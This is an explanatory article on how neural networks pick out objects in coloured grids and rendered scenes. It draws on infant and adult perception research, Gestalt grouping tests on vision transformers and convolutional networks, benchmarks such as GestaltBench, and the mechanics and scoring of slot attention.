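# How Neural Networks Pick Out Objects in Grids and Scenes

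## What it means to pick out an object

Object perception is the ability to see a scene as a set of separate things, each with its own place and properties. A person who looks at a kitchen table, for example, sees cups, a knife and a loaf. Neither the light that reaches the eye nor a camera's pixel values come already divided into objects, so the person or computer receiving them has to do the dividing. The human visual system does this quickly and with no sense of effort. Artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numerical weights, may or may not do something similar. Researchers have looked for this ability in them using photographs, computer-rendered scenes and puzzles on coloured grids.

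Part of the difficulty is that people use "picking out an object" for at least four different abilities, and a network can have one without another.

### Four abilities

Segmentation divides an image or grid into regions. Recognition assigns a thing to a kind, such as car or mug. Individuation treats part of the input as one thing, distinct from the background and from other things, including things that look the same. Binding keeps track of which features belong to which object.

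Suppose two cars of the same model and colour are parked so that one is partly in front of the other. A program that labels photographs can correctly output "car", but it would output the same word for one car. A program that marks every car pixel in blue may produce a single blue region. Neither output shows that there are two cars. To individuate them, a system needs a separate representation for each, and since the cars share every other feature, only their locations can distinguish them. Individuating objects doesn't require recognising them. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) includes a picture of five objects that readers have almost certainly never seen before but can still count and compare by colour.

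The human brain seems to handle picking out objects and identifying them as separate tasks. Xu (2009), in *Distinctive Neural Mechanisms Supporting Visual Object Individuation and Identification*, used brain imaging to compare responses to four identical shapes and four different ones. The inferior intraparietal sulcus, a region towards the back of the brain, responded similarly to both sets. Two other regions, which encode shape in detail, responded to the four identical shapes as if they were a single shape.

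Binding raises a different problem. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle: red, blue, square and circle. A network that registers only which features are present therefore ends up in the same internal state for both scenes. It could instead learn a separate feature for every combination, such as red square or red circle, but Greff and colleagues point out that the representations of different objects would then lack a common format, which makes the objects hard to compare.

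Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put a number on what the feature list leaves out. They describe each scene by two strings of ones and zeros. The feature code F records which features occur anywhere in the scene. The object code O records which objects occur, where an object is a particular combination of features. The binding information in a network's representation Z is then

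I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about which objects are present and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If half the images in a test set show the red square and blue circle, and half show the blue square and red circle, F is identical for every image and supplies zero bits. O has two equally likely values, so H(O) is one bit, which a list of features cannot provide. The definition requires that no two objects have the same features, so the two cars count as two objects only if location is one of the features.

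Some psychologists think that the binding problem, as usually stated, is confused. *The Control of Event-File Management* endorses the objection that it rests on a category mistake. On this view, the brain's scattered feature maps are facts about a mechanism, so they need not conflict with the unity of a person's experience. The objection applies to the question of why experience seems unified, but not to the example of the two shapes, where the problem is a missing bit of information.

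### The human standard

Infants provide a useful standard of comparison because they know so few kinds of things. An adult may find the edge of a mug by recognizing a mug; a four-month-old mostly cannot. From experiments on infants, Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, derived four principles by which people divide visible surfaces into objects:

- Cohesion: two points belong to one object only if an unbroken path of surface runs between them.
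- Boundedness: two points belong to different objects only if no such path exists.
- Rigidity: people see bodies as moving rigidly wherever the scene allows it, so two surfaces with different rigid motions look like two bodies.
- No action at a distance: people see separated objects as moving independently wherever the scene allows it, so surfaces that move together, with no visible gap, look connected.

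Spelke (1994) later regrouped these constraints under cohesion, continuity and contact.

Researchers can test boundedness in someone who cannot talk by watching where they reach. In *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy*, von Hofsten and Spelke (1985) sat eight five-month-olds in front of a small box with a larger box behind it. The boxes touched in one display and stood 2.2 centimetres apart in the other. The front of the small box was the same size and distance from the infant in both displays, and the same coloured speckle covered everything, so colour could not mark the boundary. The experimenters reasoned that infants reach for the edges of the nearest thing they perceive as a unit. When the boxes touched, the infants contacted the small box 144 times, the large one 219 times and both at once 45 times. With the gap, the counts were 167, 119 and 20. All eight infants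 directed a larger share of their reaches to the small box when it stood apart.

The shift is consistent, but the preference behind it is less certain. In a later experiment, eight other infants saw the same separated, motionless boxes and reached for them about equally, 133 times for one and 141 for the other. Von Hofsten and Spelke suspected that trials with a moving background, which half of these infants had seen first, had influenced their later reaching, but acknowledged that these infants might simply have differed from the earlier ones.

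Adults use these principles but also group by static regularities such as matching colour and aligned edges, known as Gestalt cues. In the experiments that Spelke reviews, three-month-olds treated two touching objects as one although they differed in colour, texture and shape. "Human" object perception is therefore a different target for young infants than for adults. This matters for coloured grids, which have no depth and, in a single picture, no motion. Little more than connectedness carries over to them from Spelke's principles, so a solver must also use cues that the youngest infants in these studies did not use.

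*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) gives the classic account of binding, which concerns adults. In this theory, the visual system registers simple features, such as colour and orientation, early and across the whole visual field at once. Joining them correctly into objects requires focused attention, which moves from one location to the next. Without attention, people may join the wrong features and see an "illusory conjunction", such as the colour of one letter on the shape of another.

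The theory predicts how long people take to find things. In the first experiment, six adults searched cards that held 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. In the conjunction condition, they looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so each wrong letter had either the right colour or the right shape. In the feature condition, they looked among the same letters for anything blue or any S. When the target was present, each additional letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the conjunction search and only 3.1 milliseconds to the feature search. When there was no green T, each letter added 67.1 milliseconds, roughly twice as much as when there was one. People who check items one by one and stop at the target would show about this difference, because on average they find it halfway through.

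On cards with a single letter, people found the green T as fast as the other targets, which suggests that it was not simply a harder target. Treisman and Gelade also had people look for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. That search was slower overall, but its times did not rise in a straight line with the number of items, so difficulty alone does not produce a straight-line increase. The straight line is still indirect evidence that people check items one by one, because a process that handles all items at once but slows down as their number grows could produce a similar result. Kristjánsson and Egeth (2020) describe a theory that later work has sometimes supported and sometimes corrected, and that remains remarkably influential.

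### Innateness and grain

Spelke's findings contribute to a larger hypothesis, core knowledge, which holds that humans have early and possibly innate systems for representing objects, number, space and agents. Whether these systems are innate is disputed. *Perception of Object Persistence* (Bremner, Slater and Johnson, 2015) offers a perceptual account instead, in which young infants need several cues together to perceive that a hidden object persists, and infants a few months older are less constrained. The infants in the experiments above were three to five months old and had already had months of visual experience, so the results show that these abilities appear early but not where they come from. The contrast with adults is also disputed. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) mentions counter-evidence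 that infants of this age do respond to closeness and connectedness.

Rutar and colleagues find no single account of what an object is. Gestalt psychologists start from how elements group together, and developmental psychologists start from how things behave. A third tradition starts from what a creature can do with a thing, which depends on the creature. For example, a person can drink from a full cup, but a spider could drown in it.

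Choosing one account of what an object is does not settle how finely to divide a scene. A mug is an object, but its handle may be one too, and so may a set of six mugs. Feldman, in *What is a visual object?* (2003), argued that no single cue decides such cases. Connection does not, for example, because people see two crossed sticks as two objects even though they are connected. He proposed describing a scene as a tree, with small elements at the bottom and larger groups above them. At each branching point, the parts either have some special relation, such as lying on one line, or have none. An object is a group whose own parts are specially related but which has no special relation to its neighbours. By this definition the handle is not an object, because its attachment to the mug is a special relation. Feldman therefore added a degree of objecthood, defined as the regularity within a group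 minus the regularity of its relation to the rest, and the handle scores high on that scale. The original definition also implies that six mugs scattered over a table are six objects, while six in a neat row could count as one.

People can pick out either whole objects or their parts. *Individuation of objects and object parts rely on the same neuronal mechanism* cites experiments by Porter and colleagues in which people took in a small number of parts at a glance, as they do with whole objects, provided that the parts were in distinct places. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) note that a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, and that a network trained in the usual way, to reconstruct its input, has no reason to prefer either. They built two networks that divide images into objects and parts, and compared the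 results with parts that people had marked. By a common standard of overlap, the networks found 2.2% and 1.7% of the marked parts. These scores measure agreement with one human way of dividing objects, so low scores do not prove that the networks' own divisions are useless. When a language model answered questions about pictures, part representations worked about as well as whole-object ones for one network and better for the other.

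### Grids, rendered scenes and the networks that process them

Coloured grids are one of two kinds of test material that recur in this field. They come from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Every cell has one colour from a small palette, with no shading, texture or blur, so a failure to find the objects cannot come from poor image quality. What counts as an object depends on the puzzle. A block of red cells may be one object in one puzzle and a row of separate tiles in another.

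Rendered scenes show simple solids under artificial light. The best-known set, CLEVR, places cubes, spheres and cylinders of various colours, sizes and materials on a plain surface. The program that draws each image also stores a list of its contents, so researchers can score a network exactly. However, the list fixes in advance how finely a scene is divided into objects, and the scenes leave out most of the hard cases, such as handles, rivers and horses with riders.

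Many of the networks tested are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, can be cut into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The patches follow a fixed grid regardless of what the image shows, so one patch may contain parts of different cars and a strip of asphalt. The network turns each patch into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and adds information about the patch's position.

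The patches then exchange information through attention. From each embedding the network computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of patch i with the key of every patch j, and a close match gives patch j a large weight wᵢⱼ. The weights for patch i sum to one. The network then takes the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, applies some further learned arithmetic, and adds the result to the embedding of patch i. Over many such layers, information from the patch that shows a car's bonnet can reach the patch that shows its door. A transformer computes the weights for all pairs of patches at once, so its attention has little in common with attention in Treisman and Gelade's sense, which visits one place at a time. The procedure has no built-in representation of objects, so if the network represents them, it has learned to do so.

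### Three kinds of evidence about a network

The simplest evidence is the network's answers, which show whether it can do a task and sometimes where it goes wrong. Huang and colleagues asked a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text, to describe one block in a grid of figures. It described a triangle with an X inside, a mixture of two neighbouring blocks. Such errors became much rarer when the experimenters supplied the blocks as separate images, which suggests that the model could recognize the shapes but had trouble keeping them apart. Correct answers are harder to interpret, because a network might estimate the number of cars from the total area of car-coloured pixels and be right on most photographs without picking out any individual car.

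A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen network's activations, the numbers the network computes for a given input, to test what information those activations contain. In the framework of Huang and colleagues, the probe is trained to predict the object code, and its average cross-entropy error can never fall below H(O | Z). H(O) minus that error is therefore a lower bound on the binding information. A poor score may mean that the information is absent, that the probe was too simple, or that it was trained on the wrong activations. In the vision transformers they tested, the single embedding that summarizes the whole image contained less than half of the binding information in scenes with several objects, while the patch embeddings taken together contained almost all of it.

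A probe can score well even if the network hasn't picked out the objects. The raw pixels also contain all the information about which objects are present, and a powerful enough probe could extract it by finding the objects itself, so researchers prefer simple probes. Even a simple probe's success shows only that the information is available, and the network may never use it.

Researchers test whether the network uses this information by altering the activations and watching the output. They might swap the activations that seem to carry colour between the patches of the red square and those of the blue circle. If the model then reports a blue square and a red circle, it relied on those activations for colour, as the researchers supposed. If the answer stays the same, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. If the answer turns to nonsense, the swap may have produced a combination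 of activations that no real image would cause, and researchers learn little about how the network handles ordinary pictures.

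## Grouping by similarity, closeness and closure

In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists began to describe the cues people use to group the parts of a still picture. A simple pattern can illustrate each cue.

In a row of identical dots with alternating narrow and wide gaps, people see the two dots on either side of each narrow gap as a pair. This is grouping by closeness, or proximity. In a square grid of dots with alternating red and blue rows, people group by similarity and see horizontal stripes, even though each dot is as close to the one above it as to the one beside it. Where two dotted curves cross like an X, people see two smooth lines crossing rather than two bent lines touching at their corners. They group the dots that continue in the same direction, a cue called continuity or good continuation.

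Closure is the tendency to see an incomplete outline as a complete shape. *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks through Gestalt Theory* (2018) gives the example of a letter G with two gaps in it, which is physically three separate strokes. The Kanizsa triangle is a more striking case. Three black discs, each missing a wedge like Pac-Man, sit at the corners of an imaginary triangle with their gaps facing inwards. People see a white triangle on top of three whole discs, and they see its edges even where the paper is uniformly white. Psychologists distinguish modal completion, in which people see an edge that isn't there, from amodal completion, in which they take a shape to continue behind something else, as the discs seem to do behind the triangle.

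Early Gestalt researchers relied on what observers said they saw, while later ones timed their responses. Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a test in which people see four panels and point out the odd one. In the baseline version, each panel contains one dot, which is in a different place in the odd panel. The experimenters then add another dot at the same position in all four panels. The new dot alone doesn't show which panel is odd, but it can form a pair that is closer together or farther apart in the odd panel than in the others. People answered 0.38 seconds faster when the pairs differed in this way. They were 0.22 seconds faster than baseline when the pairs differed in slope, and 0.36 seconds faster when two added dots made a straight line in some panels and a bent one in others. For closure, researchers measure how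 fast people find a fragmented shape or how well they tell two such shapes apart. Performance changes steadily with the length of the visible edges, according to the studies that Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) cite in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*.

Grouping does not determine which side of a boundary is the object. In the picture of a vase between two faces, the same contour can be the edge of the vase or the edge of the faces. In figure-ground assignment, the viewer sees one region as the figure, a shaped thing in front, and the other as the background, which seems to continue behind it. People tend to see the convex region as the figure. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Experience matters too, since people are more likely to see a silhouette as the figure if it suggests a common object.

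### How attention could group patches

Similarity could affect grouping in a vision transformer through the attention weights. Suppose a picture has two red patches and one blue patch, and one layer's queries and keys both encode colour, so that the match score is 2 for red with red and 0 for red with blue. The network takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Each red patch then gives a weight of e²/(2e² + 1), or about 0.47, to itself and to the other red patch, and 0.06 to the blue patch, so it takes in information mostly from red patches. Embeddings also contain position, so a layer can score nearby patches higher in the same way.

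Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, propose such an account of vision-language models. They translated the patch embeddings of successive layers into words. Words for local features, such as "fur", were most common in the middle layers and gave way to object names, such as "bear", in deeper ones. The link to Gestalt cues is an analogy, and the shift in words does not show that attention between similar patches caused the change. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that patches on one object develop similar embeddings, and that the strength of this pattern predicts how readily people group the same regions.

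Similarity alone cannot produce closure. In the Kanizsa triangle, a white patch inside the triangle is identical to one outside it, so a rule that groups similar patches would join the triangle to the page. If each disc is turned so that its wedge faces outwards, the picture contains the same shapes, but people no longer see a triangle because the edges of the wedges no longer line up. To find the triangle, a network therefore has to compare edges across the gaps between discs.

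Attention can compare edges because a network learns its queries and keys separately. A query from a patch with an edge running off its right side could match the key of a patch where an edge enters at the same height on the left. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) looked for this behaviour in seven vision transformers. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. They drew random blobs and slid one patch of a blob's outline in and out of line with its neighbours. For each head, they divided the neighbours' attention to this patch by their attention to it after a rotation, which kept the pixels but broke the contour. In some heads, mostly in the first four layers, this ratio peaked when the outline was unbroken.

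Disabling the five most sensitive heads also made it harder to decode whether two patches belonged to the same blob, and the effect was often larger for intact blobs than for scrambled ones. These heads track a contour from one patch to the next, which is simpler than bridging the empty space between two discs.

### From convolutional networks to masked autoencoders

Early tests of closure gave conflicting results. They used convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image and combine the local outputs layer by layer. Baker and colleagues (2018) trained the last layer of one such network to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, and it could also sort rectangles with illusory edges. They added random noise to the images to find which pixels influenced its decisions. In people, this method picks out pixels along the illusory edges, but in the network it did not.

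Kim and colleagues objected that a network could complete a shape internally without leaving any trace in such a map. They showed triangles with only the corners visible to a network trained on photographs, and computed

C = s(aligned, complete) − s(disordered, complete)

Here s is the cosine similarity between the network's activations for two images, which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Aligned corners are placed as in a triangle, and disordered corners are the same corners rotated. C was positive and rose with the length of the visible edges. The effect disappeared when the same type of network was trained on random noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. An untrained network showed a weaker effect, so part of it came from the architecture.

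In *Finding Closure*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on nine convolutional networks. C rose clearly with edge length in five of them and stayed near zero in the other four. When notched discs replaced the corners, the effect was negligible in all nine. This may be because a correctly oriented corner is already part of a triangle, so a network that detects local pieces could score well on corners without completing the triangle.

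Biscione and Bowers adapted the test with added dots for 16 networks and measured the distance between their activations for two images. Most convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs showed human-like effects of closeness and alignment, but only at the output. In the middle layers, the added dots made the images harder to tell apart, whereas people are thought to group parts before they recognize objects. Vision transformers were less consistent. Three of the four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, showed the reverse of the human effect. Some positive effects turned negative when cosine similarity replaced Euclidean distance, so part of the disagreement in this literature came from the choice of measure.

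Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported more favourable evidence for self-supervised networks in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*. They studied masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing photographs with missing patches. They reduced the activations of selected heads to three numbers per location and displayed these as colours. The inside of a Kanizsa triangle differed in colour from its surroundings only when the discs lined up. Along a dotted curve, the blank gaps had activations similar to those of the dots. Across 1,495 photographs, a single direction in the activations clearly separated the pixels of marked objects from the background. A convolutional network trained by reconstruction showed the same separation, which suggests that the training task matters at least as much as the architecture.

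The same researchers also measured sensitivity to overall layout, which they consider necessary for Gestalt grouping. Each trial contained a photograph and two altered versions that kept its local textures but scrambled its layout. The image whose activations differed most from the others counted as the network's choice. Some networks trained by reconstruction outscored the 32 human participants, who saw the images for 0.8 seconds and received no hint about what to look for. Further training on classification lowered the scores. Li, Wen and colleagues describe the connection between this sensitivity and Gestalt-like behaviour as correlational. The colour displays are also limited evidence, because they show that activations differ between the triangle and the page but not that later layers use the difference.

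Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, tested how a masked autoencoder uses distant parts of a picture. They hid one segment of a broken outline and had the network fill it in. Rotating five distant segments changed the filled-in segment, even though its immediate neighbours stayed the same. They then further trained copies of one network on either 100,000 photographs or versions of them that kept local texture but broke up the objects. The copies had to fill in the hidden edges of Kanizsa squares and similar curved shapes. The copy trained on intact photographs scored 0.52 for agreement with the intended edges, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other scored 0.26.

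These results show that experience with whole objects helps a network use the layout of a picture to predict what is missing. They don't show that the network is subject to the same illusion as people, because the experimenters hid the gaps between the discs and the network had to fill them in, whereas people see an edge across a gap that is visibly blank. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) argues that most current networks don't register the illusory edge that people see where two offset sets of parallel lines meet.

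### Editing figure and ground

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, went further and altered activations to see whether the figure changed. They used BEiT, a vision transformer that fills in a missing patch by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. Its input was 10,000 pictures of darts, four-sided shapes like an arrowhead with a notch at the back. If S is the dart and H(S) its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it, then the notch is

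M = H(S) \ S

which means everything in the hull that is not in the dart. The experimenters hid the patches that cover M. If the network fills them with black, the dart becomes a triangle and the notch becomes part of the figure. If it fills them with white, the notch remains background. BEiT reliably favoured the triangle.

Each head adds its output to a running total, and the network picks a code from the final total. Arnold and Gröbner could therefore calculate how far each head pushed the total towards the black codes or the white ones. The total stayed near balance through most of the network and moved clearly towards black only in the last layer. One head in the first layer pushed slightly but consistently towards black, and a head in a later layer pushed towards white. When the experimenters multiplied the first-layer head's output by 0.3, the predictions shifted from the triangle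 to the notched dart.

This is stronger evidence than a colour map, because a change inside the network altered what it produced. However, all later layers depend on the first, so weakening a head there could disturb many computations, and the shift does not prove that the head encodes convexity. The experiment also covers only one network and one family of synthetic shapes. Other kinds of grouping may depend on other heads. Li, Lin and colleagues listed the 16 heads in their masked autoencoder whose removal most harmed the continuation of a line. None of these heads was among the 16 that mattered most for placing the edges of Kanizsa figures accurately.

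### Grouping in a model's answers

A network's activations may contain information that its answers don't reflect. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared the responses of 45 models with published data from people. Fifteen were encoders, which turn an image into embeddings and produce no text, and 30 were foundation models that answer in words. For closure, the models had to identify each of 80 filled black silhouettes from 16 options. For similarity, they had to pick the odd one out of three coloured marks or three photographed objects, and count the colours in a scatterplot.

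On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than the ten human observers, who averaged 72%. Athreya and Malladi also asked whether the models failed on the same pictures as people, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen by chance, given how accurate each is. If two observers are each right 72% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on about 60% of the pictures (0.72² + 0.28²), and their κ will be zero. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.49. SigLIP, an encoder, identified 84% of the silhouettes but had a κ of only 0.37 with people. Claude Opus 4.6 identified 78% and had a κ of 0.59. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than people, only four were as consistent with people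 as people were with each other.

A silhouette has an unbroken outline, so this task tests recognition from shape more than filling in gaps. The similarity tasks are more informative about the difference between activations and answers. On the coloured marks, a model that always gave the same number would agree with people 35% of the time. Four of the seven vision-language models with downloadable weights did no better than that. The best of the seven reached 45%, while DINOv2, an encoder, reached 70%. Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the organization in the image encoders reaches the text.

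The encoders received the three marks as separate images, and a program found the most similar pair of embeddings. The vision-language models received one picture with three numbered marks and had to reply with a number. This difference in format could account for some of the gap. Even so, eight of the 23 models with private weights beat DINOv2 on the coloured marks while replying with a number.

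*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which the answer depends on how the parts of a picture fit together. It has 3,613 images, of which 2,813 belong to 12 families of tasks and 800 are ordinary animal photographs used as a reference set. One family shows animals drawn in typed characters, so that only the density of the characters reveals the shape. In another, the objects in a scene also form a word, such as white ornaments on a park bench that spell "Faith". A response earned credit only if it contained the complete target.

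The 11 vision-language models averaged 18.68% across the 12 families, and the best, GLM-5V-Turbo, scored 29.69%. Seven people, who each answered 60 questions, averaged 66.43%. On the reference photographs the models averaged 78.39%. The overall averages conceal large differences between families, as these six show:

| Content of the picture | Best model (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 88.24 | 71.43 |
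| Chinese phrase with parts of its strokes missing | 78.10 | 62.86 |
| Mirror-reversed text | 78.50 | 37.14 |
| Animal drawn in typed characters | 47.35 | 68.57 |
| Word formed by the objects in a scene | 8.38 | 82.86 |
| Animal formed by the layout of a scene | 5.03 | 80.00 |

The human figures are rough because each is based on 35 answers. Even so, the best model beat people in some families and almost completely failed in others. Models may also succeed in the second row partly by using language, since they can guess a familiar phrase from the strokes that remain.

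Several of the results help show whether the models fail to group elements or have trouble with the question. Pu and colleagues gave three of the models the same 60 questions that two of the human participants had answered, and scored them the same way. The models scored 18%, 28% and 30%, while the two people averaged 67%. Pu and colleagues also explained how each kind of picture works in the prompts, which are printed in the appendix. For the pictures made of typed characters, for example, they told the model to ignore individual characters and look at the overall shape.

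The two sets of disguised animals provide a more direct test. Both were made from the reference photographs, and the question for both is which animal the image shows. The 11 models averaged 76.56% on the black and white patches but 14.47% on the typed characters. GLM-5V-Turbo fell from 88.24% to zero. The models can evidently name animals in reply to this question, so the format cannot explain the drop. GLM-5V-Turbo described one cow made of characters as a portrait of a person with long hair, which is a whole shape but the wrong one. The problem also persists in newer models. GPT-4o named 47% of the animals made of characters, and the later GPT-5.5 named 1%.

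Pu and colleagues also ran a test that did not require naming. Three models and seven people saw grids of nine images and selected every image that contained a given target. The models solved none of the 12 grids that used typed characters, hidden words or hidden animals. On the grids with black and white patches, they succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 57% for people. The models' performance therefore differed between kinds of picture when they selected images, as it had when they named targets.

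For other families, poor grouping is not the only explanation for a low score. GPT-4o transcribed all 107 mirror-reversed English sentences and none of the 107 Chinese phrases, which suggests that it had trouble with the Chinese script. Some models may have declined to name a real person when asked to identify the subject of an abstract portrait. The average of 18.68% therefore reflects failures of reading and knowledge as well as grouping, and perhaps some refusals.

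Even when the answers clearly miss the whole object, they don't show where the model failed. The encoder may never have grouped the characters into a cow, or its patch embeddings may contain the cow but the language model fails to use them. In a model with downloadable weights, a probe could help distinguish the two. If a simple probe could identify the animal from the patch embeddings, the failure would lie after the encoder; otherwise, the encoder would be the more likely source.

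## Slot attention: building objects into the network

The networks in the previous section have no part reserved for objects, so any grouping is a by-product of training. Slot-based networks pass everything they encode about an image through a small set of vectors called slots, each meant to represent one object. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced what has become the usual way of filling the slots. In its basic form, the method learns from images without labels or outlines.

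### From an image to slots

An encoder first turns the image into N lists of numbers, x₁ to x_N, one for each location. Each list encodes where the location is and what the image looks like around it. The researchers choose the number of slots, K. The network draws the initial slots, s₁ to s_K, at random from a single normal distribution whose mean and spread it has learned. Because all slots come from the same distribution, none is reserved for cars or for the left side of the picture. The draws must be random because slots that started out identical would receive identical updates and stay identical.

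The network then compares every input with every slot. Learned linear maps produce a query q(sⱼ) from each slot, and a key k(xᵢ) and a value v(xᵢ) from each input. The match score is

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

where D is the length of the queries and keys. A softmax turns the scores into weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The denominator sums over the slots, so each input's weights add up to one across the slots. A slot can take a larger share of an input only if other slots take less, which is why researchers describe the slots as competing.

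Each slot then collects the weighted mean of the values:

uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ

Dividing by the total weight means that a slot doesn't receive a larger update just because it covers a larger area. A gated recurrent unit, a small learned network that controls how much of an old value to keep, then combines uⱼ with the old slot, and another small network adjusts the result. Locatello and colleagues ran this loop, from comparison to update, three times per image during training.

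The softmax over slots causes the division. In ordinary attention, each query's weights sum to one over the inputs, so two slots could both take most of their information from the same car while no slot represented the car beside it. The rest of the loop resembles k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Unlike k-means, slot attention lets several slots share an input, and the network learns how to compare inputs with slots and how to update the slots.

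Competition makes the network divide the image, but whether it divides it into objects depends on the training task, which is to rebuild the image from the slots. The decoder processes each slot separately. It copies the slot to every position of an empty grid, adds information about position, and computes a colour ŷⱼ and a mask value for every pixel. Another softmax over slots turns the mask values into weights mⱼ that sum to one at each pixel, and the rebuilt image is Σⱼ mⱼŷⱼ. Training reduces the squared difference between this image and the original. A slot can hold only a short description, and a plain red cube is easier to describe than half of the cube together with half of a blue ball. In simple scenes, dividing the image into objects is therefore an efficient way to rebuild it.

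### A worked example

Suppose four inputs form two obvious pairs, (1, 0) with (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 1) with (0.1, 0.9). The two slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses the original vectors as queries, keys and values and omits the recurrent update, so each slot becomes the weighted mean of the inputs. An adjustable multiplier replaces the division by √D.

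The input (1, 0) has a dot product of 0.6 with the first slot and 0.4 with the second. Multiplied by 10, these become 6 and 4, so the first slot receives e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴), or about 0.88, of that input. Its shares of all four inputs are:

| Input | First slot's share, scores multiplied by 10 | First slot's share, no multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| (0, 1) | 0.12 | 0.45 |
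| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.17 | 0.46 |

With the multiplier, the weighted mean moves the first slot to about (0.82, 0.18) in one step and to about (0.95, 0.05), the mean of the first pair, in the second. The other slot moves to the second pair in the same way. Without the multiplier, the first slot moves to about (0.54, 0.46) and then (0.52, 0.48). Both slots approach (0.5, 0.5), the mean of all four inputs, where they would be identical and represent neither pair.

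A softmax over slots therefore separates the inputs only if the competition is sharp enough. If the slots start almost alike, the multiplier in this example has to exceed about 2.4, because below that each step shrinks the difference between them. A real network has no hand-set multiplier, but it can get the same effect by learning larger queries and keys.

A different starting point shows why the softmax has to run over slots. If the slots start at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.55, 0.45), both closer to the first pair, one step with the multiplier of 10 moves them to about (0.60, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.60). The second slot has moved towards the second pair, which the first slot matches less well. If the softmax ran over the inputs, as in ordinary attention, the slots would move to about (0.83, 0.17) and (0.69, 0.31), and after a few more steps both would represent the first pair.

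### How researchers score a division

Two scores dominate this field. The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, considers every pair of pixels and checks whether the network and the correct answer agree on putting the two pixels together or apart. If R is the share of pairs on which they agree and E is the share expected by chance, then

ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

A perfect division scores 1 and a random one about 0, though many papers multiply the score by 100. Researchers usually count only pixels that belong to true objects. This version, called foreground ARI, does not penalize a mask for spilling far into the background.

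Mean best overlap, or mBO, compares whole masks. The overlap between two masks is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For each true object, researchers find the highest overlap with any predicted mask, then average these values over all objects. The score rewards tight outlines but does not penalize extra masks.

The two scores can rank the same errors in opposite orders. In a picture with one object of 100 pixels and two objects of 10 pixels each, a network that cuts the large object in half gets a foreground ARI of 0.37 and an mBO of 0.83, while a network that merges the two small objects gets 0.97 and 0.67. The number of pixel pairs in an object grows with the square of its size, so ARI heavily penalizes splitting a large object and barely penalizes merging small ones. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) left foreground ARI out of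 their comparisons because it favours networks that merge too much, although their own method had doubled the score on one dataset.

### Success on simple scenes, failure on photographs

Locatello and colleagues tested slot attention on three sets of synthetic images. Its foreground ARI, out of 100, was 98.8 on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, 91.3 on flat coloured shapes and 99.5 on Tetris-like blocks. The score for the blocks excludes one of five training runs, in which the network cut the images into stripes. When the researchers replaced slot attention with an ordinary network that filled a fixed, ordered list of slots, the scores fell to 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1.

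The slots also worked in scenes with more objects than the training scenes contained, once the researchers added more slots. The method also works without rebuilding images. In another experiment, Locatello and colleagues trained the network to list each object's position, shape, colour, size and material. Its attention weights divided CLEVR scenes into objects with an ARI of 78, even though it was trained without object outlines.

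In *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images*, Yang and Yang (2023) tested whether this success carried over to real objects. They trained slot attention and three older methods on several sets of images, each with about two to six objects. All four methods did badly, even on sets where the objects had been cut out of photographs and placed on a blank background.

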